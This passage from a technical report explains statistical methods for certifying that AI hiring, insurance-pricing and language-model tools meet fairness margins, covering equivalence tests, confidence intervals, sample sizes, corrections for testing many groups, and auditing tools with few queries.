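The assessor gets the same answer by checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within the margin. The interval is 90% because there is one test for each end of the margin, each at the 5% level. The chance of false certification is still at most 5%, since the true gap cannot be beyond both ends at once. For the hiring tool, the interval runs from 0.3 to 7.7 points.

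If the provider submitted data on 20,000 applicants of each sex and the selection rates were unchanged, the interval would narrow to 3.2–4.8 points. The table compares three rules for issuing a certificate.

| | 1,000 men and 1,000 women | 20,000 men and 20,000 women |
|---|---|---|
| Measured gap | 4 points | 4 points |
| 90% confidence interval | 0.3 to 7.7 points | 3.2 to 4.8 points |
| p-value for a gap of zero | 0.07 | Below one in a trillion |
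| Certify unless the data show some gap | Certificate | No certificate |
| Certify unless the data show a gap above five points | Certificate | Certificate |
| Certify only if the data show a gap below five points | No certificate | Certificate |

If a tool has a real gap of four points and the margin is five, collecting more data makes it less likely to pass a rule that certifies unless the data show some gap, but more likely to pass an equivalence test. Certifying the tool is reasonable even though the gap is real, because the certificate would state that the gap is below five points, and the data support that. If four points is too much, the margin should be smaller.

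According to Lo and colleagues, fairness software mostly ignores sampling error and checks only whether the measured value is in an accepted range. The hiring tool would pass such a check. With 1,000 applicants of each sex, a tool with a true gap of exactly five points would also pass about half the time, and one with a true gap of seven points would pass about 18% of the time. An equivalence test would certify the first tool about 5% of the time and the second about 0.5% of the time.

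The method also works for impact ratios. To show that a ratio is between 0.80 and its inverse, 1.25, Huang and Hooker test whether the ratio's logarithm is between −0.223 and 0.223. For the hiring tool, the 90% interval for the ratio runs from 0.85 to 0.99, so the tool meets this condition even with 1,000 applicants of each sex. Under a rule with both a maximum gap and a minimum ratio, it would still fail on the gap.

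Huang and Hooker allow three verdicts. A firm passes if the whole interval is within the tolerance and fails if the whole interval is outside it. If the interval crosses the limit, the verdict is "Insufficient Information", which does not count as a pass and should lead to more data collection. The hiring tool would receive this verdict. Such results may be common. In the experiments in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026), audits of models with gaps near the tolerance were often still inconclusive after a realistic number of queries.

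Some assessors combine the approaches. *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (2026) describes a company's evaluation of software used in deciding whether to authorise medical treatment. The evaluators first tested for any difference in error rates between groups, but based their main assessment on confidence intervals and a tolerance band. This sequence is sound as long as the assessment continues even when the first test finds no significant difference.

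### Certificates for finding no difference

*Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tests the null hypothesis that every group's disparity is zero. If the p-value is at least as large as the chosen significance level, the paper's algorithm returns the verdict "Model fairness certified". The equivalence test is designed to prevent certification based on a failure to reject this null hypothesis.

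The method reweights the data. Each of the *n* people has a weight *p<sub>i</sub>*, and the weights add up to 1. To test a candidate disparity ε, the assessor looks for the most even set of weights under which the data would show exactly that disparity:

$$L(\varepsilon)=\max\left\{\prod_{i=1}^{n} n\,p_i \;:\; p_i\ge 0,\ \sum_i p_i=1,\ \sum_{i\in G}p_i\,(M_i-\theta-\varepsilon)=0\right\}$$

*G* is the group, *M<sub>i</sub>* is a person's result (for example, 1 if selected and 0 if not), and θ is a reference value, such as the selection rate for all applicants. *L* equals 1 when the candidate disparity matches the data exactly, and falls as the weights become more uneven. If ε is the true disparity, −2 log *L*(ε) follows a chi-squared distribution in large samples. The assessor can therefore compute p-values and confidence intervals without assuming that the data follow a particular distribution,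 such as a bell curve.

A certificate from this procedure shows only that the data are compatible with equal treatment, not that the gap is small. The hiring tool, with a p-value of 0.07, would pass even though its true gap could be over seven points. The test's significance level protects the provider by limiting how often a perfectly fair model fails, but it sets no limit on false certification. With enough data, almost every real system would fail, because hardly any treats two groups exactly alike.

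The fault is in the decision rule, so an assessor could keep the calculation but pass the tool only if the whole 90% empirical likelihood interval is within the margin.

Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, a follow-up published in October, replace the zero with a tolerance but still presume compliance, so their test certifies violations. They reason that falsely declaring a violation may harm regulators and organisations. For early warnings, they offer more sensitive versions that accept more false alarms. The main test produces a lower bound on the disparity. For the hiring tool, a one-sided 95% lower bound from the ordinary formula is 0.3 points, so the data indicate some disadvantage for women but do not show that it exceeds five points. This test would suit an enforcement agency, but passing it is not evidence of compliance.

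Tang and colleagues' February paper stated that the chi-squared result still held when the assessor estimated the reference value from the same data, but their October follow-up requires the error in that estimate to be negligible. That error would not be negligible if the reference were the selection rate of 1,000 men, which is as uncertain as the women's rate. An assessor who treated the men's 50% as exact would get a p-value of 0.01 for the hiring tool instead of 0.07, and would wrongly report clear evidence of a difference.

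Cherian and Candès (2024), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, rightly place the burden of proof on the claim of fairness. They certify a group only after rejecting the hypothesis that its disparity exceeds the tolerance. They regard false certificates as more harmful than false accusations, so across all the groups in an audit they limit the chance of issuing even one false certificate, but limit only the expected share of accusations that are false.

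### Choosing a method for the data

Once the assessor has settled the presumption, the kind of data determines how to compute the result.

| Method | Data it suits | When it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Two-proportion z-test | Yes-or-no decisions about large groups | A group has very few selections or rejections |
| Fisher's exact test | Yes-or-no decisions about small groups | An assessor reads "no significant difference" as equality |
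| Permutation test | One measure at a time, including average scores | The groups' scores vary by different amounts |
| Regression with controls | Prices or decisions with several legitimate causes | The controls or the standard errors are wrong |
| Bootstrap interval | Measures with no simple formula | A group is very small |
| Empirical likelihood interval | Skewed amounts, such as premiums | Everyone in a group has the same result |
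| Individual fairness test | Scores for similar applicants | Nobody agrees on what makes applicants similar |

Nearly all these methods assume that the people in the sample are independent of one another. If one woman applies for thirty jobs and the assessor counts her as thirty women, the interval will be too narrow.

They also assume that the provider did not use the test data to choose the tool. Raghavan and Kim point out that developers, unlike courts, use statistical parity tests as a target while building a model. If a provider tried twenty versions and submitted the one with the smallest gap on the test data, part of its result would be due to luck. Cen and Alur warn that reusing data across audits undermines the statistical guarantees, so the assessor needs applications that the provider has not seen.

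#### Tests for yes-or-no decisions

The *two-proportion z-test* divides the gap by its standard error, which gives 1.79 for the hiring tool. For two groups, the chi-squared test that Raghavan and Kim mention is the same test, since its statistic is the square of this number. The test applies even though the tool always gives the same answer for the same application, because chance affects who applies.

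The assessor can apply the z-test to error rates by restricting it to the relevant people. Among qualified applicants, the tool selected 75% of 600 men and 80% of 500 women. The p-value is 0.049, so this gap is just significant, although the gap in overall selection rates is not. The 90% interval runs from 0.9 to 9.1 points in women's favour, so the tool would fail an equivalence test with a five-point margin. Taskesen and colleagues suggest Welch's t-test for this comparison, adjusted for randomness in the number of qualified people in the sample.

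Equalized odds compares both true positive rates and false positive rates, and the errors in the two comparisons may be related. Taskesen and colleagues test both together by calculating how far the data would have to move for the classifier to count as fair, and rejecting fairness if that distance is too large. They work this out for logistic classifiers, a common type of model. A certifier could more simply run an equivalence test on each rate and require the tool to pass both.

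The z-test relies on an approximation that fails in small samples. If a tool selects 9 of 10 men and 4 of 10 women, the z-test gives a p-value of 0.02. *Fisher's exact test* treats the total of 13 selections as fixed and calculates the share of possible ways to distribute them among the 20 applicants that are at least as uneven. This gives a p-value of 0.057, so the difference is significant at the 5% level under the z-test but not under Fisher's test. Fisher's assumption fits a tool that fills a fixed number of interview places. In its standard form, the test checks only for equal rates, so a certifier would need a different exact method to test against a margin.

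A *permutation test* shuffles the labels "man" and "woman" among the applicants thousands of times and counts how often the shuffled data show a gap at least as large as the real one. Shuffling assumes that both groups' results have the same distribution. Equal rates guarantee this for yes-or-no decisions, but two groups' scores can have the same average and very different spreads, in which case the test may reject equality too often or too rarely. The test also doesn't directly show a certifier whether the gap is below five points, because shuffling simulates data with no gap.

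#### Regression with controls

Regression estimates a gap while holding other factors constant, but Huang and Hooker show that the usual standard errors are wrong for pricing algorithms. The ordinary formula treats the difference between the actual price and the regression's prediction as random noise. A pricing algorithm normally quotes the same price for the same customer every time, so the difference is really a part of the pricing formula that the regression missed, and it may be larger in some neighbourhoods than in others. The corrected formula, known as a *sandwich estimator*, uses each customer's own prediction error:

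$$\widehat{\text{Cov}}(\hat\beta)=(X^\top X)^{-1}\Big(\sum_i x_i x_i^\top \hat r_i^{\,2}\Big)(X^\top X)^{-1}$$

Each row *x<sub>i</sub>* of the table *X* contains a customer's group and control variables, *r<sub>i</sub>* is the prediction error for that customer, and β̂ contains the estimated effects. The standard errors are the square roots of the diagonal entries.

Huang and Hooker tried this on car insurance premiums that 34 Illinois insurers quoted for a hypothetical 30-year-old teacher across 923 zip codes. They compared majority-nonwhite zip codes with the rest, controlling for local claim costs and for location in Chicago. The corrected standard errors ranged from 0.69 to 1.78 times the ordinary ones, so no single adjustment would have corrected them all.

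All 34 insurers failed the equivalence test. The estimated gaps ranged from $34 to $158 a year, while the limit was $18.51, or 5% of the average premium. For the insurer with the smallest gap, the 90% interval ran from about 8% to 11%, entirely above the 5% limit. An ordinary test for any difference would also have flagged every insurer, so the equivalence test did not change the outcome. The data were coarse, since they covered only one driver profile, described neighbourhoods rather than individuals, and used a statewide measure of claims costs that the insurance industry disputes.

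The correction mattered more for proxy discrimination. Colorado's draft rule would penalise any change in a variable's coefficient when race is added to the model, but Huang and Hooker require the change to be statistically significant and larger than 10%. The usual formula greatly overstates the uncertainty because it treats the models with and without race as independent, although both describe the same prices. Using that formula, the test flagged none of the 34 insurers. With the corrected formula, the change was significant for all of them, and for 16 it was also larger than 10%. Their test fixes the worst flaw in Colorado's, although the 10% threshold is a matter of their judgement.

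#### How reliable are the intervals?

The bootstrap works for almost any measure, but it resamples the existing data, so it cannot add variation that the data lack. If a tool rejected all 20 women who applied, every resample would contain only rejections for women, and the bootstrap would estimate zero uncertainty in their selection rate. Empirical likelihood fails in the same case, because no reweighting of 20 rejections can produce a positive selection rate.

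Simulations show whether a 95% interval contains the true value 95% of the time. Tang and colleagues ran 2,000 simulations for each of several settings, measuring squared prediction errors in two, five or ten groups. Empirical likelihood intervals contained the true values between 93.7% and 95.5% of the time, and bootstrap intervals between 89.4% and 93.3%. For a faster variant of empirical likelihood, the rate dropped to about 91% with ten groups and 2,000 observations.

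With two groups, the bootstrap's coverage was about 90% at both 2,000 and 8,000 observations, which is puzzling because in theory it should approach 95% as the sample grows. In Cherian and Candès' own simulations, the coverage of intervals meant to reach 90% rose from 84% with 100 observations to 90.5% with 1,600. Tang and colleagues' comparison may therefore reflect how they set up the bootstrap as much as the method itself. The speed of their own method is also a minor advantage for a single audit, since Cherian and Candès could audit 1,275 groups in under seven seconds on a laptop.

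False certificates are a more serious concern. In one of Cherian and Candès' simulations, every group was almost exactly at the tolerance, and the chance of at least one false certificate was supposed to be 10% but was 14.5% with 100 observations, 17% with 400 and 9.5% with 1,600. The simulation used squared errors, which are harder to handle than yes-or-no decisions, so a hiring audit would probably do better. But an assessor with a few hundred applicants should simulate the procedure on similar data before relying on its stated error rate.

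#### Tests of individual fairness

In the definition of individual fairness that Cen and Alur use, a scoring system *f* must satisfy

$$D\big(f(x),f(x')\big)\le L\cdot d(x,x') \qquad \text{for every pair of applicants } x, x'$$

where *d* measures how different two applicants are in ways that matter for the job, *D* measures how different their scores are, and *L* sets how much the scores may differ for a given difference between the applicants. The requirement has to apply to scores, because any cut-off for a yes-or-no decision will separate some applicants who are almost identical.

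A single bad pair violates the requirement, and any untested pair might be bad, so a provider could never meet the burden of proof by sampling. The certificate would therefore have to allow a small share of bad pairs. For example, if 300 pairs drawn at random contained no violation, the assessor could say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of all pairs violate the requirement.

Tests that swap the names on a résumé also use pairs. The two decisions in a pair are related, so the z-test for separate groups is wrong here. McNemar's test uses only the pairs in which the decisions differ. In Gao, Jiang and Yan's experiment, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured white names by 2.12 points. If the 24,024 pairs were independent, the 90% interval for that gap would run from about 1.9 to 2.4 points. The model would pass an equivalence test with a five-point margin, even though only the name could explain the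 difference. Name-swap tests therefore need a much smaller margin than comparisons of real applicants.

### The burden on small providers

Presuming non-compliance puts providers with few applicants at a disadvantage. Suppose a start-up's tool has screened 100 men and 100 women and selected half of each. The 90% interval for the difference in selection rates runs from −11.6 to 11.6 percentage points, so the tool cannot pass with a five-point margin even though its measured gap is zero. With 1,000 of each, a tool with no true gap would still pass only about 45% of the time. A large competitor with a real gap of four points could pass if it had enough records. The certificate might then help established companies keep out newcomers with fairer products.

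One reply is that a presumption of compliance would shift the burden to applicants, who have even less data than a start-up. Another is that "insufficient information" is not an accusation, and a provider with that verdict can keep collecting data. The second reply is convincing if the certificate is voluntary, but if the law required one before sale, a start-up with that verdict could not sell its tool.

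A more practical answer is to make evidence cheaper to collect. A provider can measure selection rates by running its tool on old applications. A regulator or standards body could keep a large confidential set of applications and let small providers test their tools on it. The results would apply only to similar applicants, so a tool for hiring surgeons would need different data from one for hiring warehouse staff.

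The assessor could also report the smallest margin that the data support. Cherian and Candès prefer such bounds because they give more information than a yes or no. Using the records of 2,525 defendants whom COMPAS had labelled high-risk, they certified with 90% confidence that precision was at least 1.87 points higher for Black defendants than for white ones. For the hiring tool, the assessor could state with 95% confidence that the gap is below 7.7 points. For the start-up's tool, the bound would be 11.6 points at the same confidence level. Neither statement would count as a pass, but an employer could use them to compare the two tools, and the start-up could apply for a full certificate once it had more applicants.

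## How confident must the assessor be, and how much data does that take?

With an equivalence test at 95% confidence, a tool whose true gap is just beyond the margin has at most a 5% chance of being certified, and worse tools have a smaller chance. The 5% limit is a convention, and drug regulators typically use 2.5% for a comparable one-sided test, according to *Using Bayesian Statistics in Confirmatory Clinical Trials in the Regulatory Setting* (2023).

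The share of certificates that are wrong depends on how many of the applicant tools are non-compliant, as well as on the confidence level. Suppose 1,000 tools apply, every non-compliant tool is just beyond the margin and has about a 5% chance of passing, and every compliant tool has an 80% chance. If 100 tools are non-compliant, the assessor issues about 5 false certificates and 720 correct ones, so fewer than 1% are false. If 900 are non-compliant, the assessor issues about 45 false certificates and 80 correct ones, so 36% are false. An employer who relies on a certificate presumably cares about this share.

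### Setting the level from the costs of error

A regulator could derive the level from the harm that each kind of mistake does. *Risk-Calibrated Process Capability Approval with Finite Samples* (2026) does this for factory processes. Let *P* be the probability, given the data, that the true gap exceeds the margin. Certifying the tool has an expected cost of *P* times the cost of a false certification, and refusing it has an expected cost of (1 − *P*) times the cost of a false alarm. Certifying is the cheaper choice if

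$$P\le\frac{c_{\text{false alarm}}}{c_{\text{false alarm}}+c_{\text{false certification}}}$$

The limit is 20% if a false certification is 4 times as bad as a false alarm, 5% if it is 19 times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. Unlike a p-value, *P* also depends on what the assessor believed before seeing the data, but the two roughly agree when the assessor starts with little information. In that case, *P* for the hiring tool is about 33%, so certifying it would make sense only if a false certification were no more than about twice as bad as a false alarm.

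The losses from wrong decisions are hard to quantify. *Statistical Significance Revisited* (2026) accepts that losses can guide the choice of threshold, but objects to requiring this everywhere, because some losses are intractable and differ between the people who use a result. Here, a false certification mostly harms women who lose interviews, while a false alarm mostly harms the provider. No calculation can settle how many lost interviews equal one lost sale, so the ratio is a political judgement. Publishing it would at least let people debate whether 19 to 1 is right.

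Another approach bases the significance level on the applicant's financial incentives. For drug trials, *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (2023) recommends a level of about *C*/(4*R*), where *C* is the cost of the trial and *R* the profit from approval. A firm that wants to make money will apply only if its chance of approval is at least *C*/*R*. Since the chance of a false approval is at most *C*/(4*R*), no more than a quarter of approvals should be false. According to the paper, that rate is acceptable because withholding an effective drug is typically worse for society than approving an ineffective one.

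Suppose a fairness test costs €20,000 and a certificate is worth €1 million to the provider. The formula gives a level of 0.5%. At the usual 5%, a provider that knew its tool was just beyond the margin could expect to gain €50,000 from a €20,000 test. Running software on old applications costs much less than a drug trial, which is a reason for a stricter level than 5%.

However, making a test stricter can reject good products without preventing more false approvals. *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (2025) finds a critical significance level in its model of drug approval. Setting the level any lower prevents no more false approvals, but it causes additional effective drugs to be rejected, and these are the ones with low revenue. An overly strict fairness test could likewise reject a fair hiring tool made for a small specialist market.

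### Fixing the numbers before the test

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) borrows a procedure from aviation, where a critical function such as flight control may fail at most once in a billion hours. A public authority first sets an acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs it applies to. The developer then feeds the system many slightly altered inputs, such as road images with added glare, and calculates an upper bound on its failure rate. The system passes if the bound is no higher than the authority's figure. Anyone who can query the system can repeat the test against the same public numbers.

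The result also depends on the confidence level, which is not one of the two parameters that Levy and Perl assign to the authority. A developer who could choose 90% instead of 99% would pass more easily, so the authority should set the confidence level too.

Their example of certifying a failure probability of one in a billion at 99% confidence is much harder than they suggest. They calculate the bound with Hoeffding's inequality, which makes few assumptions about the data. If the developer observed no failures at all, it would require

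$$n\ge\frac{\ln(1/0.01)}{2\times(10^{-9})^2}\approx 2.3\times10^{18}$$

images. An exact calculation for failure-free trials would require 4.6 billion. Levy and Perl acknowledge that Hoeffding's bounds are conservative, but do not work out the number.

When selection rates are near 50%, the extra data required to use Hoeffding's inequality instead of the usual formula is modest. If a tool's measured gap is zero and the margin is five percentage points, certifying it at 95% confidence takes about 1,200 people per group with Hoeffding's inequality, compared with 540 with the usual formula.

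Levy and Perl state that their framework does not address fairness. Its order of work would still suit fairness testing, since an authority could publish a margin and a confidence level just as it would a failure rate. Its measurements fit less well, because one missed pedestrian is a failure of a braking system, but one rejected woman is not a gap. A gap is a difference between two rates, both of which have sampling error. Altering inputs slightly does not measure that difference either, since a tool could give every application the same answer after a slight alteration and still select 50% of men and 46% of women. The closest match is a name-swap test, which alters the applicant's apparent group.

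*Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing* (Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms, 2023) makes a broader proposal that explicitly includes fairness and gender bias. It criticises the draft AI Act for requiring extensive documentation but no testable level of quality. It calls for a precise definition of where the system will be used, minimum performance requirements based on its risks, and a test on independent random samples. The definition must specify how to draw one case at random, for example from all applications for warehouse jobs that Austrian employers received in 2026. The final Act still leaves the thresholds to the provider.

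Nessler and colleagues also argue that representative training data do not guarantee a fair model, because training does not give every example equal influence. They reject fixed sets of test cases too, because information about the cases can leak into development. A confidential set of applications on which small providers could test their tools would carry the same risk. The authority could reduce it by drawing a new random sample from a much larger pool for each test and giving the provider only the result.

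### How many people the test needs

Nessler and colleagues accept that high confidence will often require large samples. For an equivalence test, the number of people in each group is

$$n=\frac{(z_{1-\alpha}+z_{1-\beta})^2\,\big[p_m(1-p_m)+p_w(1-p_w)\big]}{(\delta-|\Delta|)^2}$$

Here δ is the margin, Δ the true gap, α the significance level and 1 − β the power, which is the chance that a compliant tool passes. The *z* values, taken from the normal distribution, are 1.645 for a 5% level and 0.842 for 80% power. With selection rates near 50%, a margin of 5 points and a true gap of 2 points, the formula gives 2.487² × 0.5 ÷ 0.03², or about 3,400. If the true gap is zero, the tool could fail at either end of the permitted range, so the second *z* value rises to 1.282.

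The table gives the number of people needed in each group for 80% power.

| True gap | 10% level | 5% level | 1% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 1,300 | 1,700 | 2,600 |
| 2 points | 2,500 | 3,400 | 5,600 |
| 4 points | 22,000 | 31,000 | 50,000 |

The sample size needed depends far more on the true gap's distance from the margin than on the confidence level. Tightening the significance level from 5% to 1% adds 50–60% to the sample, while a true gap of 4 points rather than 2 requires nine times as many people. If the hiring tool's true gap is 4 points, it would have only about a 64% chance of passing even with 20,000 men and 20,000 women. Its provider might do better to reduce the gap than to collect more data.

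Providers do not know their true gap or selection rates when they plan a test. In *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023) suggest estimating the rates from training data, an earlier audit or a small pilot study. Their formula is for a test that presumes compliance, but they note that internal auditors may prefer to swap the hypotheses.

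#### When only qualified people count

A test of true positive rates uses only qualified applicants, so the assessor has to divide each group's variance by the share of that group who are qualified. Suppose 60% of men and 50% of women are qualified, as in the hiring example, and the true positive rates are near 75% with a true gap of 2 points. The test then needs about 4,700 applicants of each sex instead of 3,400. If only 10% were qualified, it would need about 26,000.

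Singh and colleagues compared the two measures for a model that predicts income from US survey data. Detecting the model's 9-point gap in selection rates between Black and white people would take data on 855 people. Detecting its 11-point gap in true positive rates would take 1,379, or 1.6 times as many. Larger gaps are easier to detect, so if the two gaps were the same size, detecting the one in true positive rates would take more than twice as many people.

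*Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* (2025) proposes supplementing scarce outcome labels with unlabelled cases, which could reduce the number of cases in which the assessor has to find out whether the person was qualified.

#### Small minorities and low selection rates

These figures assume groups of equal size. If one group makes up 7% of applicants and the assessor samples applicants without regard to group, the total sample needed when the true gap is 2 points rises from 6,900 to about 26,000, of whom 1,800 belong to the smaller group. The assessor can avoid much of this increase by drawing more of that group's applications from old files. Singh and colleagues show that the most efficient split makes each group's sample size proportional to its standard deviation on the chosen measure, so the two samples should be nearly equal when selection rates are similar.

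Verifying a minimum impact ratio takes more data when the tool selects a small share of people. Suppose the true selection rates are equal and the assessor has to show that the ratio is between 0.80 and 1.25. This takes about 340 people per group if the tool selects half of them, but about 6,500 if it selects 5% and about 17,000 if it selects 2%.

Many audits have far less data. *Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment* (2025) reports that test sets in research on higher education rarely include more than 2,000 people. Even split evenly into two groups, 2,000 people would be too few for any row of the table at the 5% level. The paper suggests pooling data from several institutions.

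### Testing fourteen groups at once

Seven ethnic categories divided by sex make fourteen groups. If an assessor tests a perfectly fair tool for a difference in each group at the 5% level, and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95<sup>14</sup>, or 51%.

Equivalence tests have the opposite problem. Suppose every group must pass. A non-compliant tool has at least one group beyond the margin, and that group passes at most 5% of the time, so the chance of falsely certifying the tool is at most 5% however many groups there are, without any correction. But if each test has 80% power and the tests are independent, a fair tool passes all fourteen only about 4% of the time (0.8<sup>14</sup>). The real figure is usually somewhat higher, because comparisons with the same reference group tend to succeed or fail together.

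When approval requires passing many tests, *Hypothesis testing and confidence sets* (2021) recommends raising the power of each one. In its example, a factory must pass on 224 separate aspects, so to approve a good factory 90% of the time, the regulator needs a 99.95% chance of passing it on each aspect. Similarly, for an 80% chance of passing an acceptable AI system on all fourteen groups, each group's test needs 98.4% power. This takes about 3,300 people in every group if all the true gaps are zero, and 8,000 if they are all 2 points.

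#### Two kinds of correction

Assessors who look for violations do need a correction, and which one depends on how they will use the results. *Family-wise* control limits the chance of making even one false rejection across all the tests. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests, so each of fourteen tests uses 0.05 ÷ 14, or about 0.0036. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) recommends it only for groups that do not overlap. The guarantee also holds for overlapping groups, because it relies on adding up the risks of the separate tests, but the correction may then be stricter than necessary.

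*False discovery* control limits the expected share of false findings among all findings. Tang and colleagues use the standard method, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. The assessor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the *k*th with *k*/14 × 0.05. The assessor then finds the last p-value at or below its limit and flags every group up to and including that one.

Suppose the four smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.006, 0.009 and 0.02, and the rest are above 0.10. The limits for the first four are 0.0036, 0.0071, 0.0107 and 0.0143, so the procedure flags three groups. Bonferroni flags one, and an assessor who made no correction would flag four.

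A regulator that intends to fine a provider over any flagged group should use family-wise control, since a single mistake could lead to an unjust penalty. An investigator listing groups to examine further can tolerate a few false leads, so controlling the false discovery rate is enough. A certificate that names compliant groups individually needs family-wise control over false certifications, because each listing is a separate assurance of compliance.

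Overlap between groups matters more for false discovery control. Tang and colleagues prove their result for groups that share no members, whereas Cherian and Candès also cover overlapping groups if the outcome is yes or no. They also suggest a way to choose groups from the data, in which the assessor splits the records, searches one part for groups that seem to fare badly, and tests those groups on the other part.

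Early-warning tests can raise alarms that carry no information about disparity. In their October paper, Tang and colleagues offer two screening tests. With the settings in their simulations and a large sample, the more sensitive test would flag a group exactly at the tolerance about 12.6% of the time, which is reasonable given that it catches more violations. But it would also flag 5% of groups with no disparity, however much data the assessor had. This happens because one component of the test compares two random halves of the same group, which doesn't measure how that group fares against others.

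### Groups too small to test

Dividing people by race, sex and age soon produces groups with only a handful of members. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) describes the point at which uncertainty about a group's disparity exceeds the disparity.

Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, propose a test that changes with the size of the group. It starts by counting the people selected and rejected, both in the group and among everyone else. If all four counts are at least 30, the assessor uses an ordinary large-sample test for a difference. If any count is smaller, the assessor takes these steps:

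1. Start from a *prior*, a description of which rates are plausible before seeing the data. The default treats all combinations of the four outcomes as equally plausible.
2. Update the prior with the four counts.
3. Draw many plausible pairs of selection rates from the result and calculate the gap for each pair.
4. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of these gaps, called a *credible interval*, and report a disparity if it excludes zero.

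Ferrara and colleagues tried the adaptive test on models trained on US census records and on COMPAS data, using 20 random splits of each dataset. They compared it with a fixed rule that flagged any gap above 10 points. In one small COMPAS group, the fixed rule found a violation in about half of the splits, while the adaptive test gave the same result in every split. In a large census group, the adaptive test detected a gap that the fixed rule missed because it was under 10 points. Whether that is an improvement depends on the margin, since a certifier who allowed 10 points would consider the group compliant.

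The clearest benefit is for tiny groups. The table gives 95% intervals for the gap between each group and everyone else in how often the census model predicted a high income. A negative number means the model predicted a high income less often for that group.

| Group | People | Large-sample interval | Credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Girls under 18 of "other" race | 2 | −20.4 to −19.2 | −19.0 to 48.8 |
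| Asian-Pacific Islander men over 65 | 12 | −27.1 to 4.1 | −17.6 to 17.6 |
| Black people | 1,522 | −13.0 to −9.7 | −12.7 to −9.7 |

The large-sample formula gives an absurdly narrow interval for the group of two girls, because the model predicted a low income for both, so the data show no variation. The bootstrap gives the same interval for the same reason.

The credible interval represents the uncertainty better, but for such a small group it depends heavily on the prior. With the default prior, two unfavourable decisions give an expected favourable rate of 25%, compared with about 20% for everyone else. On average, the method therefore estimates that the group is favoured, even though nobody in it received a favourable decision. With a prior based on the training data, the interval was −24.0 to 1.4 instead.

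In the census data, moving the switch from 30 to any other cut-off between 10 and 1,000 hardly changed the number of violations. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against intervals based on the normal distribution when there are fewer than a few hundred data points. It recommends Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which works well in small samples. An assessor could use one of these for every sample size.

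If a group is too small, no result can show that it is disadvantaged. Ferrara and colleagues call this the "no-power" zone. If a tool rejects 90% of all applicants, for example, the test cannot detect a disadvantage in a group of fewer than 35, even if every member is rejected. Their algorithm would report "no statistically significant violation" for such a group, which is true but useless for certification. The measure in *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* has a similar weakness for certification, because it counts only the part of a disparity that chance cannot explain. That helps developers avoid adjusting a model to noise, but the smallest groups will tend to score well because they have so little data.

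#### What the certificate should say

If the assessor refused a certificate until every group had enough members, almost no tool would get one. Widening the margin for small groups would be worse, because the smallest minorities would have the weakest protection. If the report left small groups out, an employer could assume they had passed.

A better certificate would list such groups as not assessed and give their numbers. Suppose the hiring tool selects 12 of 30 women over 60, compared with 500 of 1,000 men. The 90% Wilson-based interval for the difference in selection rates runs from 5 points in the women's favour to 24 points against them. The certificate could report those figures, state that it does not cover women over 60 as a separate group, and set a deadline for the provider to supply more data. If the tool had selected only 2 of the 30, the evidence of a violation would be strong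 enough to refuse the certificate despite the group's small size.

The authority should set the minimum group size, so that a provider cannot escape a test by defining groups narrowly. It should also require the provider to look for more data first, for example by pooling records from several employers. A name-swap test can add some evidence, since the assessor can create as many applications as needed.

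### Fewer queries to a language model

With tools built on language models, the assessor may have plenty of test cases but have to pay for each answer. Name-swap tests are expensive because they need small margins, which take many pairs to test. In the hiring experiment described earlier, GPT-3.5-turbo made different decisions on the two applications in about one pair in seventeen. For a model with that rate of disagreement and no true gap, an equivalence test with a margin of half a percentage point would need about 20,000 pairs.

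When Vohra and Ravikiran asked models to rank candidates, their first results were too imprecise to rule out a penalty of 0.067 ranking positions, the margin they had declared. After adding 12,000 places in hiring rankings, they could rule out any penalty above 0.052 positions for hiring. For lending and medical triage, the bounds were still 0.132 and 0.232, both above the margin. They decided to add the hiring data after seeing the first estimate, and they kept this extension separate from their planned tests. A certifier should set the rules for adding data in advance, because checking the results repeatedly can raise the risk of certifying an unfair system.

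*Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to reduce the number of queries by choosing them carefully. The method estimates the gap between groups in *AUC*, the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. The auditor first queries the model on a small, varied sample, then trains two smaller models to reproduce the scores received so far, one with the largest gap those scores allow and the other with the smallest. The true gap should lie between these two values. The auditor next queries the cases where the two smaller models' scores differ most, and repeats the process until the range is narrow enough.

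In a test on online comments with a deliberately biased classifier, the method took 144 queries to reach an average error of 0.02, compared with 5,956 for ordinary stratified sampling. When GPT-4.1-mini inferred people's occupations from short biographies, the method took 340 queries and stratified sampling took 1,748. The advantage shrank when less precision was needed. For an average error of 0.05 with GPT-4.1-mini, the method took 148 queries, compared with 212 for stratified sampling.

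The method reduces only the number of queries. The auditor still needs a pool of cases with known outcomes and groups, about 50,000 in each of these experiments, and the method estimates the gap within that pool. If the pool contained only 1,000 men and 1,000 women, the gap among future applicants would still be uncertain, even if the auditor knew the model's answer for everyone in the pool.

The method also gives no firm guarantee of confidence. The range contained the true gap more than 95% of the time for the comments, but less often for GPT-4.1-mini, which differs greatly from the small models that imitate it. Hartmann and colleagues advise treating the range as a practical guide in such cases. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) proves that the number of queries can be reduced only so far, because any auditor who makes too few will misjudge some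 models with at least a given probability. An assessor could use the method to find likely problems with fewer queries, then issue or refuse the certificate based on a random sample large enough for the equivalence test.

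## What documents should accompany the test results?

An assessor needs enough documents to repeat the test and to judge whether it was the right one. If the provider of the hiring tool submitted only two selection rates and a confidence interval, the assessor could not check them. The assessor would not know which version of the tool made the decisions, which applications the provider left out, or how many earlier tests went badly.

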